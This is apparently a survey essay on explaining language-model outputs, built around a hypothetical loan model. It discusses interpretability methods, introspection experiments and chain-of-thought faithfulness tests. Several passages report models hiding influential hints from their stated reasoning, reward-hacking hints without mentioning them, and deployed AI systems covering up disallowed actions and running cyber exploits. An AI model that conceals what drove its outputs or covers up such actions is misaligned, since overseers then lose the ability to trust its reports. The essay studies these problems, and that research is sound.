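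One reply is that the observer was explaining the refusal, which did come after the paragraph. But effects can also help explain the paragraph itself. For example, animals have hearts that pump blood well because earlier hearts that did so made the animals' ancestors more likely to survive and have offspring. Ku and colleagues compare training to evolution in this respect, since both shape a system by what it has to do.

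Many chatbots are trained partly by having people rate answers, with software adjusting the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters found confident answers more convincing and rated them higher, the model would learn to write confidently. It would then have written a confident paragraph about the courier partly because of how earlier answers affected the people who rated them. The lender could produce the same result without any training, by keeping the instructions that led to the paragraphs its officers followed most often.

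This reply works only if people's reactions shaped the model or its instructions. Training explains GPT-4's trouble with the number 29, but that explanation doesn't involve an effect on anybody, because the training task was to predict text. A confident tone might also come from learning to predict text, if the text was confident. Researchers could investigate by training two copies of a model, one on ratings of how convincing its answers are and the other on ratings of their accuracy, and comparing the tone of their answers.

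If the convincing copy turned out more confident, an engineer could still trace how it produced a particular paragraph. Training would explain why the model has a mechanism that produces confident text, and the engineer would explain how it works, so the pluralists are right that the accounts don't compete in this case.

### What the listener already believes

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes correct explanations from good ones, and argues that theories of explanation for AI must take account of the audience. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, propose a definition that considers both causes and audience. They start from counterfactual explanations, which cite a fact that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. They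 argue that a definition must also consider how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explainer could offer.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had earlier made explanation depend on the listener's beliefs. As *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) sets out his view, people ask for explanations of things that surprise them, and an explanation reduces the surprise. In its simplest form, X explains E if

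P(E | X) > P(E)

where P stands for the listener's own probabilities, as they would be if the listener did not yet know that E had happened. Someone who knows nothing about asbestos will be no less surprised by a man's lung cancer on hearing that he worked with it. The explanation also has to include how often people who work with asbestos develop the disease.

Even when the cause is the same, a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. The courier knows that he was out of work for four months, but not that the model weighs this heavily against applicants. An engineer who knows how the model treats such gaps but hasn't read his file would need to be told about the gap instead.

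An explanation must do more than reduce surprise, because a false statement can do that too. If the courier believed his debts had driven the recommendation, the refusal would surprise him less. A counterfactual condition rules out that explanation, since lowering his debts would have made almost no difference.

Mahon and colleagues' approach therefore favours causal accounts over justifications when someone asks why the model recommended refusal. It doesn't obviously favour looking inside the model, because the result of editing the file satisfies the counterfactual condition as well as a pattern of activations does. The courier also has beliefs about job gaps but none about activations. If the question is why the officer refused, the observer's account also qualifies, because the officer would probably have approved the loan without the paragraph. The credit manager's rule about debts would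 qualify only if it had made a difference to the recommendation or the refusal.

Mahon and colleagues also argue that good explanations of language models' outputs are hard to produce. The loan case suggests one reason. Small changes to many lines of the file might shift the probability of refusal slightly, and a lender writing to thousands of applicants doesn't know which of those lines each applicant would be surprised to hear about.

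*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also takes the listener's goals into account. It measures an explanation by how much better the listener can expect to do with it than with their earlier beliefs alone. Good explanations are usually short and tell the listener something new, but a listener with unusual beliefs or aims may be better served by one that is neither short nor new. If the courier wants to reapply, he needs to know about the job gap. If he wants an exception under the lender's policy, it would help him more to learn that exceptions exist, even though their existence played no part in producing the recommendation.

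### What evidence could decide

Mechanists could strengthen their claim to priority by showing that knowledge of a model's internals predicts its behaviour in new cases better than experiments on its inputs do. A fair comparison would give both methods the same unfamiliar files and a similar budget. If editing files predicted the recommendations just as well, the lender would have little reason to pay for the engineer's work. The comparison would also depend on whether different researchers studying the same model's internals reach compatible explanations.

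How far a lender can rely on a model's written reasons depends on how often those reasons actually determined the model's output. If they almost always did, the lender can treat them as a reasonable guide and check only a sample. If they often did not, or if their accuracy varies from one kind of case to another, the lender has to test them before repeating them to an applicant.

For influence explanations, it matters whether the text and the reader's situation are enough to account for the effect. If officers responded the same way to an identical paragraph written by a colleague, an investigator could explain why they followed it without examining the model's internals. She might still need to examine them to find out why the model wrote that paragraph, especially if it had inferred what a particular officer wanted to hear.

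## Whether mechanistic explanations found so far hold up

Two engineers who study the same model should reach explanations that agree. If one traced the courier's refusal to a pattern for unstable employment and the other to a pattern for incomplete files, the lender couldn't rely on either until someone found out which was right. Existing tests often fail to settle such disagreements. In networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation, thousands of conflicting ones can pass the same test. Some methods also find explanations in untrained networks.

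### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests for a mechanistic explanation rule out all but one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data are compatible with only one value of it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no explanation incompatible with it passes the same tests.

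Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, and a mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network uses.

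The researchers first ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each of those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar test when they replaced Texas features with California ones. In the XOR network, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each way of computing XOR.

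Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, because several were equally simple.

Nobody can count every circuit in a language model, so it is unclear how far these results carry over. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the number no longer clearly fell beyond about four gates. A language model learns many tasks, which may leave less room for rival explanations, but it also has vastly more parts. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why. They found no sign of it disappearing in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the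 last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Redundancy is one cause of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An engineer who removes B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. A colleague who removes A may conclude the same about B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. The same experiment on B shows that B matters too, so the correct explanation includes both.

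Suppose the loan model had two patterns for job gaps, either of which could produce a refusal on its own. Suppressing one would leave the recommendation unchanged, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the pattern was irrelevant. She would learn more by copying each pattern into the file of someone who has never been out of work. But she would first have to suspect a second pattern, and in a large model a redundant route may operate only for some inputs. McGrath and colleagues observed something similar in language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect. When they removed a component that had seemed important, others compensated and the behaviour stayed the same.

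### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the task. The analysis tested so many small regions that some were bound to pass by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

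*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned concept in it has made a mistake. Several popular methods make this mistake. For instance, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a network's activations with a few active features, and found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.

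The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. The researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, and on those of 100 copies of it with random weights. At every layer, the probes on the real BERT did far better than guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies.

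A probe can succeed on a network with random weights because much of the information is already in the words. Passing a review through random weights scrambles it but does not erase the difference between "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can learn to tell the scrambled versions apart. A probe for job gaps in the loan model could succeed for the same reason, since the courier's file states the gap and almost any network would pass on some trace of it.

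Some results held up when the researchers compared them with random networks. Probes for parts of speech still did better on BERT's middle layers than on the same layers of the random copies. In another language model, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, and 0 meant predictions no better than always guessing the average. Predictions from the lists of numbers that represent the words before the model does any computation scored about 0.45. Random layers reduced the score to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model does learn something about geography, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would greatly overestimate how much.

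The proposed test counts how often random networks do as well as the real one:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the real network. If the engineer's probe finds job gaps better in the loan model than in any of 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If six of the 20 do at least as well, p is 7/21, or 0.33, and she has little evidence that the model learned anything about job gaps in training. The test often takes little work, because some comparisons require her only to scramble one layer or shuffle the labels on her examples.

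Passing this test would show that the pattern comes from training, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Even interventions can mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that methods that search for a match between a network and a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks too, because a flexible enough search can find some combination of activations that produces the desired result. An intervention is more convincing if the engineer chose the pattern and predicted the result beforehand than if she tried thousands of patterns until one worked.

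*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a way to compare explanations produced by different methods. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which should answer a stated set of questions correctly. Its error is

L = average of D(a, a′)

where a is the network's actual answer to a question, a′ is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. One question might be what the loan model would recommend if the engineer suppressed the job-gap pattern. Researchers may choose different questions for different purposes, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation answers them is a matter of fact. If several incompatible explanations have the same low error, researchers should report all of them instead of presenting one as the mechanism.

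A researcher could still choose questions that favour her own explanation, but readers would be able to see that she had. Asking fewer questions can't make an explanation look more certain, because removing a question doesn't rule out any rival explanations and may bring back some that the question had ruled out.

### Competition from simpler methods

An explanation can be useful even if others fit equally well. If the engineer's account correctly predicts which applicants the model will refuse, the lender may not care whether a rival account predicts the same. But the lender would still want to know whether a cheaper method would also predict the refusals correctly.

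Sparse autoencoders have done badly in such comparisons. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* in 2025 and made research on the method a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in language models and steer their outputs. The linguist Christopher Potts mentions this result in *Methodological disaster zone*, along with the wider criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

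If the lender wanted to flag every file in which a job gap might count against the applicant, an engineer could look for the relevant feature in a sparse autoencoder, train a probe on a few hundred labelled files, or write a short program that compares employment dates. If the program worked just as well, the lender would have no reason to pay for the autoencoder. But the engineer can build the probe or the program only if she already knows that job gaps are the problem. Methods that describe a model's internals without anyone having to specify what to look for may be more useful when nobody knows what the problem is, as in Anthropic's auditing experiment.

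Attribution graphs have a different limitation. They gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, so an engineer who uses them on loan files should expect to learn little in most cases. That figure reflects the researchers' judgement of whether a graph made sense, and a graph that makes sense may still be wrong.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts responds to sceptics who say that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. Potts notes that Zeiler and Fergus used a new explanation method in 2013 to find an image classifier that was then the best available. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that continue repeated sequences, led to improvements in a rival design. These examples are good evidence that the research has been useful, but weaker evidence that anyone can reliably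 explain a particular output, because a partly mistaken account of a network can still suggest an improvement that works.

### Useful results or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how the field should respond to these results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes these as tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

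*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first and developing something more complicated only if they fail. The simple methods include changing the prompt, training a probe and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the loan case, the engineer would start by editing the courier's file and would trace circuits only if the edits left open a question that mattered to the lender or the courier.

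Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks studying a model only through its behaviour has the same drawback as debugging a program only by making it print messages as it runs. The messages reveal a little at a time, so a programmer may keep a false assumption for a long while without noticing. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program directly. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

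One demanding test of a mechanistic explanation replaces the model's activations with those the explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress.

Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained how a model does a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in new models it trained to be easy to interpret. A lender with an ordinary commercial model would need the techniques to work on existing models, and Gao guesses that they can be extended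 to do so.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter adds that even a complete answer to one question about a model would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model undermines it. If researchers settle for well-supported answers instead, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

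*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the pragmatic programme on the grounds that interpretability research takes a lot of resources, yet pragmatists compare it with methods that don't. It argues that work will then survive because it beat a baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This concern is reasonable when deciding what research to fund, since a method that loses to a probe today may lead to a better one later. But it doesn't justify the lender giving the courier an explanation from the losing method.

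A year after the Google DeepMind team's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

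One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that AI systems outside the laboratory, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which factors in its situation led to the decision. The courier is in effect asking the second question about the loan model.

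These are reasons to work on urgent problems first, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible. They also make the tests in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* more important, because a mistaken explanation of a real incident could do more harm than one of a toy network. It could lead a company to repair the wrong thing or blame the wrong cause.

### Neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

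Researchers turned to features because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, suggest that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main role, about 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable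 by its most generous measure.

Some of the earlier confusion came from the tools. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated jobs as well, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata cautions that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on how broadly they define a "job".

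*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, supports the same conclusion. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

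An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so the engineer in the loan case has to check whether the imitation works in the same way as the model. She would not need this check if she could read and label the model's own neurons.

Anyone explaining a model's behaviour by its neurons would have a great many to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for each word. In each layer, the test kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts the model had selected for that word, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a writer using the name inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed if their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number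 of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

Knowing what each part of a model represents also doesn't show how the parts work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a model's parts communicate through a limited number of shared channels, so two parts may have a strong connection that does nothing useful or even makes the model worse. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of words. A strong connection between "job gap" and "refuse" would therefore not prove that the gap affected the courier's recommendation.

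Readable neurons also don't rule out rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of ways to read the neurons in their small network as logic gates. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so suppressing just one may have no visible effect even if that neuron contributes.

### How much proof accountability requires

The right standard of evidence for an explanation depends on how people will use it. An engineer looking for a fault can act on a weakly supported explanation, because if it is wrong she loses only time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory research from its proposed tests. The engineer should have much better evidence if a regulator will use her explanation to penalise the lender, or if the lender will use it to discipline the person who built the system, because her mistake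 would then harm someone else.

Whether an explanation holds up also depends on how much it claims. The 45,543 readings of the XOR network differ in their intermediate steps, but in all of them the output depends on both inputs. Rival explanations of the loan model might similarly differ in how they connect the job gap to the refusal, but all include the gap as a cause. It would be fair to hold the lender to the part they share. Claims about what a pattern means, or what a model was trying to do, are much less secure. "The model treated the courier as unreliable" and "the model intended to deceive its grader" both depend on choosing one interpretation of the activations over others that may fit just as well.

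In the courier's case, the engineer should write down her claim and the result that would refute it before she runs the decisive experiment. Suppose suppressing the job-gap pattern lowers the probability of refusal from 0.90 to 0.20. She should then suppress 100 other patterns of similar strength, chosen at random. If 30 of them lower it at least as much, the p-value is 31/101, or about 0.31, and she may simply have disrupted the model. If none do, the p-value is about 0.01, and the effect is probably specific to the job-gap pattern.

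She should also look for rival explanations. The pattern might represent missing dates or time spent caring for a child, and she could tell these possibilities apart using files that contain one but not the others. If two explanations still fit the results, she should report both. Then she should predict the model's recommendations for files she has not yet examined. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 passed this type of test on journal references. A second engineer should also repeat the work without knowing her conclusions.

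Her findings should agree with the results of editing the file. If removing the job gap from the file hardly changes the recommendation, but suppressing the supposed job-gap pattern reverses it, she has most likely mislabelled the pattern. When the lender tells the courier which facts about him mattered, it should rely on the results of editing the file, because they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of the activations.

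The lender should have to meet the same standard when it uses a mechanistic explanation in its own defence. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the model counted her age against her. The lender's engineer finds a pattern for age, suppresses it and gets the same recommendation. This result does not clear the lender, because the model may have a second pattern for age, or may infer her age from the year she left school.

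## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

A lender that wants to know why its model recommended refusing the courier can edit his file and rerun the model, or pay an engineer to study its activations. Reading the model's stated reasons is much easier, but in the courier's case they were misleading. They cited his debts, when the job gap had produced the recommendation. Several research groups have tried to measure how common such errors are.

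### Reasons before the answer and after it

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, because a model computes each word from all the text before it. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can't have affected the answer, which was already written. A researcher can test a chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. To test a later explanation, the researcher has to compare it with other evidence about what produced the answer.

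*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that users often see neither the raw reasoning nor a full record of it. A company may publish a summary, which can leave out hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The text on the user's screen may differ again because the company wants it to be clear or persuasive. The loan officer saw only a finished paragraph. If the model had first written that the job gap looked risky, the lender's logs might contain the real reason for the decision even though the paragraph did not.

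### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Sarkar objects in principle to explanations that a model writes on request. The model produces the explanation the same way it produced the original output, by predicting one word after another, and its training favours text that satisfies the request. A real explanation would draw on the weights, activations or training data that led to the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes, it can't report them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain, and applies the same objection when a single prompt requests both the answer and the explanation. Sarkar considers even "rationalisation" too generous a word, since it implies that the model reflected on what it had done.

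Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases. Sarkar wants chatbots to state that they can't explain their own behaviour, and then give users arguments for and against the answer to weigh.

The argument holds only if the model has no access to the earlier computation. A transformer does run new calculations to write an explanation, but for each new word its attention step draws on the keys and values of all the preceding words. In later layers, those keys and values are results of the computation that led to the output. Some information about how the model reached its answer could therefore be available to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use that information.

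### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models could report a change that a researcher had made to their activations. Lindsey found a pattern for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added one of the patterns to its activations while it answered. The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

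Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The injected patterns did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not simply pushing it towards agreement. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but mentioned the ocean in the same answer.

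A second experiment is closer to explaining a past output. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its earlier output therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which Sarkar's argument would rule out. The account was still false, because Lindsey had written the word.

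Later studies repeated the injection experiment on models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that detection varied widely, with 242 detected in at least 32 per cent of trials. It also found that weakening the models' tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, which suggests that they can detect more than they normally do. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect an injection but could not reliably identify the concept, and made one up instead. A loan model with only that ability might detect that something unusual had affected its recommendation but name the wrong cause.

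Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect the injection itself. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had matched Claude's pattern of results when the only alternatives were an injection and no interference. Both also reported injections after the obsession prompt. When offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude, which is not available outside Anthropic.

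They also argue that accurate reports would not establish introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting way. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "introspection", but Sarkar's claim of principle still fails, because the program's message would depend on the state it described. The experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state, but they give users little reason to expect that any particular statement does.

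### Reporting how much each factor counted

Noticing an injected word is a long way from explaining a loan decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer by asking models how heavily they weighed different factors in a choice. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character made one kind of choice, such as between flats or between loans, and always took the option with the higher total

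ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

where each o is the option's score on one attribute, such as ceiling height, and each ω is the weight the character gives to that attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights, and common sense could not help them, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

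The researchers used a fresh set of choices to estimate how much weight each model had learned to give each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, it was close to zero. Training the models to report the weights for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

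GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights, which is the square of the correlation between the two. A similar report about the job gap would be better than a guess but too unreliable to send to an applicant. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. The models may instead have repeated facts about their own habits that they learned during training. A lender could still use such reports to learn how its model usually treats job gaps, but the reports would miss anything that affected only one recommendation, such as a stray comment in the courier's file.

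### Using explanations to predict the model

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models decide cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain each decision. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differed in no more than two respects. It made one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The researchers calculated

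G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanations and A₁ the share with them. If explanations raise the share from 80 to 86 per cent, G is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, because they have removed 30 per cent of the errors.

G was between 11 and 37 per cent for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human participants too.

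Any sensible explanation might help with prediction, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, G was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. The models appear to have some information about themselves that an unrelated model lacks, but the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

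The averages also hide the fact that between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve, so the principle it had stated can't have decided both cases. G was only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas of this kind, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes, so a lender can't assume that a result from medicine will hold for loans.

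An explanation can also predict answers well while describing the wrong steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did. The error doesn't matter much to the courier, who wants to know which facts about him would change the recommendation, but it would mislead an engineer trying to repair the model.

### Changing an answer with a hint

The best-known test of a chain of thought plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version with four steps:

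1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate,

F = acknowledged cases / influenced cases

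In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young also reports their finding that models which learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested 12 downloadable models on 498 questions with six types of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. He judged the reasoning in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three other models decided the unclear cases.

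| Model | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Rate according to word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 72 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63 | 75 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61 | 67 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57 | 80 |
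| QwQ-32B | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 37 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. For hints that cited a professor, the overall acknowledgement rate was 54 per cent according to Claude Sonnet 4 and 97 per cent according to the word search, which accepted any reasoning that reported the professor's view, even if the model then argued for the answer on other grounds. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75 per cent is nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that the model became more candid. Young used more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

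Comparisons within Young's study are safer. Model size explained little of the variation, and the type of hint mattered more. According to Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged 79 per cent of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

The largest difference was between the reasoning and the final answer. A word search alone found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and never in an answer. Young interprets this as suppression, though a model that had learned to keep its answers short might show the same gap. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8 per cent of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A lender that keeps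 only the final answer may therefore be discarding its best written evidence of what influenced the model, though even the full reasoning will sometimes omit it.

Hints work less well as a test of stronger models, which are harder to sway. If the hints change no answers, researchers have no hint-influenced reasoning to check. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal, and quote Anthropic's admission in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

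The lender doesn't need to invent a hint, because it already knows that the job gap affects its model. In the reruns of the courier's file, the model recommended refusal 90 times in 100 with the gap and 20 times in 100 without it. If the gap never makes refusal less likely, it accounts for about 70 of the 90 refusals. Suppose the reasoning mentions the gap in only 30 of those 90. Then the gap caused at least 40 refusals in which the reasoning didn't mention it.

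### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model that follows a hint can copy the answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Some researchers think its failure to mention the hint reveals little about how it handles harder problems. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, so it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back to get through a long calculation. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with distinguishing this use of a chain of thought, as computation, from its use as rationalisation.

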